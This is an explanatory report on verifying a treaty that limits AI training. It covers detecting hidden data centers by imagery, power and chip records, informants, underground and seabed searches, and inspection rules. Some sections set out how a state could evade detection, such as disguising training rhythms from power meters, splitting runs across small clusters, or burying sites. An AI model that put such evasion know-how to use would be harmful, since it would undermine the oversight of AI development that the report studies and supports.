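Heat-sensing satellites could help separate working data centers from warehouses. In December 2025, the British company SatVu released a thermal satellite image with a resolution of 3.5 meters, sharp enough to show activity in the cooling equipment and substations of a data center in Rockdale, Texas. The Rockdale site mines bitcoin, however, and bitcoin-mining chips give off heat just as AI chips do. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart suggest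 looking for buildings that stay in a narrow range of temperatures all day, because their chips run and need cooling constantly, but they doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from other kinds. An inspector would have to go inside to find out which chips a building contains.

### Electricity records

A utility can easily spot a 10-megawatt customer, which uses about 88 million kilowatt-hours a year, as much as roughly 8,000 American homes. The site's demand is also unusually steady because the chips run day and night, while offices and shops use much less power after closing.

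Many other customers have flat electricity demand too, including aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals. Bitcoin mines are especially hard to tell apart from AI data centers. The US government has identified 137 Bitcoin mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of the load can't identify a site as an AI data center.

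The number of ordinary data centers is also large. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70 percent confidence that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. They thought this was probably an undercount, because it left out many corporate and Chinese sites. The estimate also predates most of the AI building boom, so the number is probably higher now. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, they estimated 10,000 to 30,000. Utilities also have millions of other customers that draw about 0.1 megawatts.

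Electricity records are most useful when combined with images. A hospital and a data center may both draw 10 megawatts, but a hospital has an emergency entrance and visitor parking, and a building that looks like a warehouse shouldn't need that much power. Koopmanschap and Barten describe images and power records as independent, so using both narrows the list of candidates more than using either alone. This is true of large sites, but a small site has modest cooling equipment and uses a modest amount of electricity, so both methods tend to miss it.

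Power records are also available only if someone hands them over. In many countries the government owns or controls the utilities, so a government hiding a data center could withhold or alter the records. A site that generates its own electricity, as Colossus partly does, may draw much less from the utility than it uses.

### Chip records

The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced AI chips. Only three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A few companies therefore know how many chips exist and who bought them.

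Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to show how many AI chips can be traced to their owners through records. Of 20.2 million AI chips made so far, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips without a known owner.

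Knowing which company owns a set of chips doesn't reveal which building holds them. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of chips traced to a specific site at only 15 percent, the same as the share in Epoch AI's catalog in November 2025. The catalog's coverage has since tripled, but a company can own a hundred buildings and announce only a few of them.

Chip records can also put an upper bound on how many chips could be hidden. A million untraced chips would be enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips or a hundred sites of 10,000. If investigators cut the untraced total to 50,000, they could rule out a secret site of 100,000 chips without searching for it, provided that nobody has diverted chips from declared sites. This is a great advantage over searching for tunnels, which anyone with a drill can start without leaving a record.

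Data centers also need transformers, chillers and other specialized components. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests that suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal undeclared sites. A large chiller order that matches no declared data center would be a useful cue, though some of these orders would be for other buildings, such as hospitals.

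### Whistleblowers and other people

In Korea, a defector who had worked on the tunnels led searchers to the right area, but they then spent years looking for the exact place. A technician who drives to work at a data center every day knows its address and can say which chips are inside, so one such report could replace a great deal of imagery.

The number of people who know about a site therefore matters. Suppose that each of them has a 0.5 percent chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so in a year is

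1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ.

If we assume that each person who knows about a hidden data center has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent with 200 people and 5 percent with ten. The real figure for each person would depend on how well an agreement protected and rewarded informants, and it could be close to zero in a country that punishes whole families for disloyalty. The calculation also treats each person's decision as independent, but if one coworker is too frightened to speak, the others probably are too.

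Small sites have an advantage here too because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, they employ fewer people and have a lower public profile. Construction workers, truck drivers and neighbors may also notice something, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking social media posts and local news. These sources can only show that something is being built, not what it is. The two fenced yards at Ajman in May 2024, for example, could have become many kinds of facility.

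### How small a site each cue can reveal

The cues differ in what they reveal and in whose help searchers need to use them. The sizes in this table are for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| Cue | What it reveals | Smallest site it can be expected to reveal | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling units, generators, substations | About 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | Nobody |
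| Aerial photographs | The same features in finer detail and from the side | About the same, perhaps somewhat smaller | The state that controls the airspace |
| Electricity records | A large, flat load | About 10,000, among many industrial customers | The utility, and usually its government |
| Chip records | Number and owner of the chips, seldom the building | No fixed size; they limit the total that could be hidden | Chipmakers, sellers and owners |
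| Informants | Address and purpose | Depends on how many people know | At least one insider |

Deliberate concealment weakens all these cues. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They give no probabilities and say the effect of concealment needs more research.

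### What a large site takes in and gives off

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is at the top of that uncertain range. Its power needs depend on its chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and *CoreWeave Marble NC* give figures for two smaller sites, which the table compares with three of the largest in the catalog.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power of the computing equipment | Power per 100,000 H100-equivalents |
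|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 85 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 81 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 127 MW |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 199,000 | 237 MW | 119 MW |
| CoreWeave Marble, North Carolina | 43,000 | 36 MW | 84 MW |

To account for cooling and electrical losses, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the computing equipment by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, which gives a total of roughly 100 to 180 megawatts. Another group of researchers estimates 150 to 200 megawatts for a site of this size. The examples below use 150 megawatts.

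Nearly all of the 150 megawatts leaves the site as heat. The site would need five cooling towers with ten fans if each tower had the capacity of those in Omaha, about 30 megawatts. It would also need one substation as big as the larger ones at Colossus. Above ground, a site like this is hard to mistake for an ordinary warehouse, and it is 15 times as large as the smallest sites that Clymer's program found reliably.

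Better chips will reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2028, with 395 megawatts of computing equipment. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only 44 megawatts. Ten megawatts of equipment would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 12,000 at Colossus 2. So even if satellites keep finding every site above 10 megawatts, more computing will fit in a site below that size.

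### If the halls are underground

Putting the data halls inside a mountain hides the building, the most recognizable feature in imagery. The site still needs power and a way to release heat, and it has entrances, excavated rock and traffic.

A large underground data center has to move its heat out of the mountain. In one day, 150 megawatts would warm 400,000 cubic meters of rock, the reported volume of the whole Kumchang-ri excavation, by about 15 degrees Celsius. Removing the heat with air that warms by 15 degrees would take about 8,300 cubic meters of air a second. In a single tunnel 10 meters wide and high, that air would move at 300 kilometers an hour. The site therefore needs several big air openings or a large supply of cooling water, and either could show up in a thermal image.

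Power or fuel also has to reach the site. A power line or substation leading to a bare hillside is a good reason to look more closely. If the site burned diesel in its own generators at 40 percent efficiency, it would use about 900,000 liters a day, enough to fill 30 tanker trucks. A gas pipeline would avoid the trucks, but someone would have to build it and supply the gas.

The excavation would be large. The 10-megawatt site in Koopmanschap and Barten's example has 200 square meters of floor area per megawatt, while Ajman has 1,000, including space for other equipment. At those ratios, a 150-megawatt site would need 30,000 to 150,000 square meters. If the halls were 8 meters high, the builders would remove 240,000 to 1.2 million cubic meters of rock, or at least 24,000 truckloads at 10 cubic meters each.

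Satellites found excavations of this size at Kumchang-ri, Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain, so a big new one would have a fair chance of being noticed. But the digging starts years before the chips arrive, and a spoil heap doesn't show whether the hall will hold computers, centrifuges or grain. Power use and heat point much more specifically to a data center, but they appear only once the site is running. An agency that wants to stop a secret training run would have to get inside before then, relying on the weaker evidence from the excavation.

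Instruments on the ground could help at that point. Transformers hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power grid. At 100 hertz, a wave in solid rock is 50 meters long. Happer and colleagues used an estimated range of 10 to 30 wavelengths, so the hum might carry 500 to 1,500 meters in rock but only 50 to 150 meters in soil. Geophones on the right mountain might well detect a running data center, which, unlike tunnel digging, would make noise every day. But a pumping station or a factory would hum at the same frequency.

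Scher and Thiergart include geophysical sensing among the methods that could make secret underground construction less likely. Koopmanschap and Barten call it "a confirmation tool, not a search tool" because the sensors have to be near the suspected site, and they add that concealment can suppress the signal. These positions are compatible because blasting rock during construction is much louder than a finished hall.

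### Data centers on the seabed

The estimate of 150 to 200 megawatts comes from *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026), which concludes that hiding a data center under water is possible but unlikely. A few companies have already put computers on the seabed, in sealed steel capsules cooled by the surrounding water. The best-known example, Microsoft's Project Natick, ran 864 servers off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need several hundred times as much power.

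Teague and colleagues see repairs as the main obstacle to running AI data centers on the seabed. During 54 days of training for one of Meta's Llama 3 models, 16,384 H100 chips suffered 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Many common repairs involve unplugging a part, cleaning it and plugging it back in, which nobody can do inside a sealed underwater capsule. In Natick's capsule, servers failed about one-eighth as often as on land, but the failed ones stayed out of use until a ship brought the capsule up.

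Such a site is easiest to detect during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that this site would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions by transponder, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has turned its transponder off. The steel capsules would come from a few shipyards, which satellites can also watch. Searchers could therefore start with a few dozen ships and shipyards instead of searching a whole coastline. But if the builders finished before monitoring began, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project, satellites might reveal nothing unusual.

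A finished site is harder to find. Optical and radar satellites can't detect capsules 35 meters down, and the warm water usually mixes with the sea before it measurably warms the surface. Thermal images are likely to work only in shallow, calm water. In the researchers' example of a calm lake, a 150-megawatt site would warm the surface by about 0.7 degrees, compared with natural variations of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees in the steadier ocean basins.

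Sound travels farther. Teague and colleagues estimate that the transformers in the 75 to 100 capsules would together produce a tone of 127 to 147 decibels, measured one meter away, with an uncertainty of 15 decibels either way. They assume that a listener needs about 75 decibels to pick out the tone and that it loses 15 × log₁₀(r) decibels over r meters, so the range is

r = 10^((L − 75) / 15) meters,

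where L is the strength of the source. This gives 3 to 60 kilometers. Shallow water absorbs more sound than the formula allows over long distances, so the researchers consider 5 to 20 kilometers more realistic. Even 5 kilometers is more than three times as far as the same hum might carry through solid rock. Searchers could cover 1,000 kilometers of coast with about 100 listening stations, even at the lower end of the range.

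Many of the alarms would be false, because ships' generators, wind farms and offshore platforms hum at the same frequencies. To confirm that a sound comes from a data center, searchers would probably have to send an underwater vehicle past the source to image the seabed with sonar. The capsules would cover only 1.7 to 9 hectares, so a few passes would be enough. Most of the suspected sites would lie within 22 kilometers of the coast, in waters the state controls, and the state could easily hear the sonar. Teague and colleagues therefore think an agreement would have to give inspectors an explicit right to use sonar.

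## Inspection rules for hidden AI data centers

No treaty yet limits how much computing a country may use to train AI, but researchers have drafted rules for one, including ways to find undeclared data centers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and want governments to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely.

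The draft sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform during training. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. It would then update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

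In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at half their top speed, these chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and a larger site would take less time.

| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard such a site is to find, in the drafters' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
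| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |

The judgments in the last column assume that the country's own government is helping. The government can order owners to report their chips, go through distributors' sales records and question technicians who build data centers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures may not be enough if a government sabotages its own search.

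A hidden site with 10,000 chips could break the limit in little more than a day, long before inspectors could visit. A run 100 times larger would take the same site almost four months, which gives inspectors some chance of catching it in time. Daley argues that detecting a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. An agreement therefore needs a way to find hidden sites while they are being built or soon after they start operating.

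The problem also grows over time, because better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by about a factor of three a year. If that continued for two years, 1,100 chips could do what 10,000 do now. The draft treaty restricts research on AI algorithms partly for this reason.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart warn that geophysical sensing may not distinguish a data center from other underground works. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings, partly because a developer can split a training run among distant sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have as many chips as one site with 100,000, but each draws only about 6 megawatts. Even if splitting the run raised its cost by 30 percent, a government determined to cheat could afford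 it. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each of these sites.

Most data centers contain no AI chips. In 2024, more than 80 percent of the industry's electricity went to other computing, so inspectors who visited every large data center would waste most of their visits, and some visits would take them into classified government networks. Advanced chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories made them.

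Tracking new chips from the factory doesn't reveal where existing ones are. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries register their chips, that inspectors check random samples, and that cameras watch for removals. But a country can leave chips off its register, and stolen or unregistered chips look much like other computers from a distance. Chips that securely report their own location would help, but Scher and Thiergart thought these were at least two years away. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

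Mauricio Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centers as a separate problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and other physical signals, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors need access to a site to use the devices and sensors, so the three layers that rely on people matter most for finding a hidden data center. Satellite images are only a supplement because Baker and colleagues consider them less robust.

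The verification layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, while the technical ones still need substantial research before they can withstand a determined state. But the effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a hidden site and how loyal they are to the state, and that of interviews depends on how well people lie. Intelligence gathering can work without the host's consent, but other countries may have no way to check the findings.

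*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods. Five need little or no help from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers make up three more. The other two rely on chips that report their location or any prohibited use. No single method is reliable, so they are meant to cover gaps in one another.

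Wasil and colleagues also list ways to evade the first five methods. A state can put the data center underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, place it inside a power plant, keep the staff small, buy through shell companies, and use older or locally made chips. These tactics can defeat several methods at once. If five methods each had an independent 50 percent chance of detecting a site, 3 percent of sites would escape them all. If a well-planned site defeated three of the methods, its chance of escaping the other two would be 25 percent.

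The draft treaty combines most of these methods and relies heavily on the intelligence services of the United States and China. Each country would verify compliance independently, because neither would trust the other to police itself. The parties would share information and would not interfere with each other's national technical means. But an agency may withhold its best evidence to protect a source, and the other members would then have to accept an accusation without seeing that evidence.

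### What the rules for a visit have to settle

Instruments on the ground can confirm a suspected site but seldom find one, so the rules have to start with the evidence that leads inspectors there. The test-ban treaty accepts only technical data as grounds for an inspection. An AI agreement with the same rule would exclude testimony from a technician who knows the address, which is often the best evidence available. It could instead accept either one insider who describes the location and layout or two independent cues, such as an unexplained order for chillers and a new power line to a hillside.

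Requiring two cues reduces false alarms but misses more real sites. Suppose each cue appears at 2 percent of 1,000 innocent sites and at 70 percent of hidden data centers. Requiring one cue would flag 20 innocent sites, and requiring two independent cues would flag 0.4 on average. The chance of flagging a hidden data center would fall from 70 to 49 percent. Two cues therefore make sense when visits are scarce, and one is enough for cheaper steps such as ordering a new satellite image.

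Someone also has to approve the visit. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests using international search warrants, possibly issued by a judge appointed with the host's consent. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for short-notice inspections. The treaty lets a member demand a challenge inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating, or governments may have been unwilling to make a public accusation that could prove wrong. An annual allowance of visits, some chosen by lot, would make a visit more routine and less of an accusation.

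Inspectors need to arrive quickly because chips are portable. The test-ban treaty allows up to nine days between the request and the start of work. Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight, so 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers, which a few dozen trucks could remove in that time. Inspectors could still tell from the substation, chillers and pipework what the building was for, but not what it had computed. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. The same deadline would make sense for suspected sites.

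The instruments limit how large the inspection area can usefully be. At the pace of the Florida cave survey, ten people working ten hours a day would need 30 days to take gravity readings every 50 meters over 25 square kilometers. If the hum of transformers carries at least 700 meters through the rock, 36 geophones on a 1-kilometer grid could cover the same area much sooner. An area of 1,000 square kilometers, the maximum under the test-ban treaty, would be practical only for aerial photography and tracing power lines. An AI agreement could allow visual searches over a large area and instrument surveys over a much smaller one.

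Inspectors would need at least geophones, a thermal camera, a gravimeter and a clamp meter for power cables. Drilling should come last because it damages the site. The instruments also pick up secrets. For example, geophones on a mountain that contains a command post would record its elevators, generators and trucks. Daley wants monitoring equipment to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the inspected state check the data the equipment has kept. A geophone system could report only whether there is a steady tone at 100 or 120 hertz and where it comes from.

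Existing mines and bunkers are a harder case. The draft treaty's register covers chips and the places that house them, so it omits empty bunkers. If states also declared their large underground halls, inspectors would have fewer innocent excavations to investigate, but an enemy could use the list to choose targets in a war. One compromise is to declare only halls with a power supply or cooling system above a few megawatts. A state could also deposit an encrypted list at the start and reveal a single entry when inspectors ask about that place. This would prove that the state listed the bunker before anyone suspected it, but not what is inside now.

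If a host government withholds electricity records, other states could get grid data through espionage or measure the grid directly, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. National totals are too coarse to help. In a country that uses an average of 100 gigawatts, 1 percent of unexplained use is 1 gigawatt, enough to power a hundred 10-megawatt sites. Inspectors would need a list of every large customer with its location and hourly demand. To check the list, they could put their own meters on a random sample of substations.

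Informants need a way to leave the country as well as a way to report. Scher suggests rewards, anonymity, and asylum for informants and their families. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government project produces no such penalties, so an agreement would need its own fund for rewards. Wasil and colleagues note that a state may block employees from contacting anyone outside, and suggest regular in-person interviews. If inspectors interview everyone, the people who share information won't stand out. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room would silence many of the people inspectors most need to hear. Random visits also protect informants, because the host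 country can't tell which visits followed a tip.

Military sites are the most obvious place to hide a data center. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers on them because this makes verification much harder. For sensitive facilities, the draft treaty gives foreign inspectors less access and allows more automated monitoring. The test-ban treaty's restricted sites can cover 4 square kilometers, 2,000 times the floor area of a 10-megawatt data center, so an AI agreement that copied this rule would give a cheating state more than enough room to hide one.

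Inspectors could instead watch the boundary. Under a 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty, they monitored the gates of former missile factories for up to 13 years and could weigh large vehicles as they left and, in some cases, x-ray them. At an AI site, they could measure the power going in and the heat coming out. But measuring incoming power wouldn't work at a base with its own reactor, and Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors can generate more than 100 megawatts.

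### Fifty unexplained loads and twenty visits

Suppose a country has 1,000 customers with large, steady electricity demand. Analysts use company records and satellite images to identify 950 as smelters, paper mills, declared data centers and so on. Fifty remain unexplained, and the agreement allows 20 visits a year. Assume the country has exactly one hidden data center and inspectors always recognize it when they visit.

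If the hidden site is among the 50 and the inspectors choose sites at random, they have a 40 percent chance of reaching it in the first year and an 80 percent chance by the end of the second. They would finish the list halfway through the third year.

But the site may not be on the list. The state may have passed it off as a smelter, in which case analysts wrongly counted it among the 950, or it may generate its own power and appear in no records. Let q be the chance that the list contains the site, v the number of visits and n the number of unexplained loads. The chance of reaching the site in a year is

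q × v / n.

With q at 70 percent, 20 visits give a 0.7 × 20 / 50 = 28 percent chance of finding the site in the first year. The three and seven inspections that Moscow and Washington argued over in 1963 would give 4 and 10 percent. Visiting all 50 loads would give 70 percent, and a larger quota could not raise that. If better records cut the unexplained loads from 50 to 25 without explaining away the real site, 20 visits would give 56 percent.

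Suppose an intercepted message points to 20 of the 50 loads. The table shows how the chance of reaching the site in the first year depends on whether inspectors follow this cue, again with q at 70 percent.

| How inspectors use their 20 visits | Cue is right 80% of the time | Cue is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 by lot | 28% | 28% |
| All 20 on the loads the cue names | 56% | 0% |
| 10 on those loads, 10 by lot among the other 30 | 33% | 23% |

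Following the cue is better than choosing sites at random only if the cue is right more than 40 percent of the time. A state that knows what its opponents intercept could plant a false cue and use up a year's quota of visits. Dividing the visits between cued and randomly chosen sites gives up much of the benefit of a good cue but limits the damage from a planted one.

Even if all of the remaining 30 percent chance lay among the 950 explained loads, 20 visits to them would have only a 0.6 percent chance of reaching the site. But if inspectors never visited any of them, a state would know that it could safely disguise a data center as a smelter. Inspectors can check these loads more cheaply from a distance, for example by comparing a smelter's electricity use with the metal it ships.

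Visits that find nothing also lower the estimated chance that a hidden site exists. If analysts start at 10 percent, a year of 20 empty visits would lower the estimate to about 7 percent, and finding nothing at all 50 sites on the list would lower it to about 3 percent. Most of the remaining doubt would concern sites that were never on the list, so the next step would be to improve the list.

Inspectors would use ground instruments only at the last stage of this process. Most of the 50 would be ordinary buildings that an inspector can walk into. If a few were power lines that end at a hillside, geophones could show whether machinery was running inside the hill before the host agreed to let inspectors in. The process would miss a data center split into 6-megawatt sites if the records included only customers above 10 megawatts.

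### Checking what a site is doing

Under the draft treaty, finding more than 16 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site establishes a violation, whatever the chips are running. The inspectors would count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the makers' sales records. If the site holds 10,000 chips from a missing shipment of 30,000, the inspectors would have reason to search for the other 20,000.

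To verify an agreement that bans only large training runs, inspectors would need evidence of what the chips have done. Electricity records can set an upper bound on the amount of computation. Running at half their top speed for a year, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 300 times the draft treaty's limit. If the site used only a tenth of the electricity needed for that year of running, the bound would also fall to roughly a tenth. Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing a site's power use with what its known chips should need, which could reveal chips hidden in another room. This works less well if a site mixes old and new chips or runs other kinds of computers.

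If the agreement lets the site stay open, inspectors could monitor it with a power meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, preprint, October 2026) describes a way to tell from a facility's electricity supply whether its chips are training a model. In synchronous training, the chips all compute at once and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls with each cycle. During inference, when chips answer users' requests, they have no shared rhythm. A meter on the supply cable can record the difference without relying on the operator's chips or staff.

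The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency can miss it. Kimpson and colleagues use a Viterbi tracker, an algorithm that finds the most likely path of a changing signal through noisy data. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a large training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

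The researchers then tried eight ways for an operator to disguise training. Varying the amount of work in each cycle hid training from fixed-frequency tests in 88 percent of recordings without slowing the chips. Only an extreme form of this method worked against the tracker, hiding training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings.

A full day of monitoring is much harder to evade. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate per period would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Inspectors therefore need a stricter standard for the day as a whole. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run, the tracker still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise. This test would cause a false alarm about every two days if inspectors used it daily at 500 innocent sites.

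In small-scale experiments, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same training result by 93 to 267 percent. At those rates, an operator with 10,000 chips would get the same results as about 2,700 to 5,200 chips would produce without the disguise.

All the power data came from a mathematical model, since Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real facility with many chips. The method detects any load with a similar rhythm, so other machinery can cause false alarms. A power system that suppresses fluctuations near one per second could remove the signal. Most importantly for a newly found site, the operator can stop training when the inspectors arrive, and a meter installed that day has no record of earlier power use.

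### Whether a secret project would stay secret

Researchers disagree about how likely it is that a state could run a large secret AI project for long. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) is the most optimistic recent paper, but it deals with only one kind of evasion. A loophole in the draft treaty would have let a state split thousands of chips into clusters just below the 16-chip limit, connect them over the internet and train a model. If inspectors found one cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

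To close the loophole, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per unregistered cluster, the memory of 16 H100s. In its simulations, the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a large model and requires five times as many clusters. An evader would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI concludes that chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections would very likely expose such a project. The simulator extrapolates from smaller published experiments, and MIRI had not yet published the full report when it posted its summary in April.

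Splitting a project into many sites makes each one harder to detect but gives searchers more chances to find one. If each site had a 5 percent chance of discovery per year, independently of the others, a project with 20 sites would have a 64 percent chance of at least one being found in a year, compared with 5 percent for a project with one site. MIRI's argument is therefore convincing for tens of thousands of small clusters but much weaker for a few large sites staffed by soldiers.

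MIRI's conclusion is about what is likely, so it is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's view that nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Teague and colleagues take a position between the two, judging that a large underwater site is possible but unlikely.

Scher is more pessimistic about detecting research than about detecting large training runs. He cites an estimate that about half of the new algorithms used in two leading models took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But he notes that researchers often have to test ideas on many more chips to see whether they work at scale, which makes the work easier to detect.

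Part of the dispute is about motives. A government that signs a treaty because it fears superintelligence has less reason to build it in secret, and discovery could bring sanctions or an attack on the site. A secret project would also shrink as its chips failed, unless it could smuggle in new ones. But a state that believes its rival is complying could gain a great advantage by cheating, and a state that suspects its rival of cheating may cheat too, to avoid falling behind. Scher and colleagues name secret projects backed by member states as one of two main ways the agreement could fail, and they find it hard to predict how well their safeguards would work.

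The share of existing chips that investigators can account for may settle more of the dispute than any sensor. If each of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count were equal to an H100, investigators would have to account for 99.5 percent of them to rule out a hidden site of 100,000 chips from records alone. For a site of 10,000, they would have to account for 99.95 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million or so chips to remain untraced, which is about 5 percent of the total.
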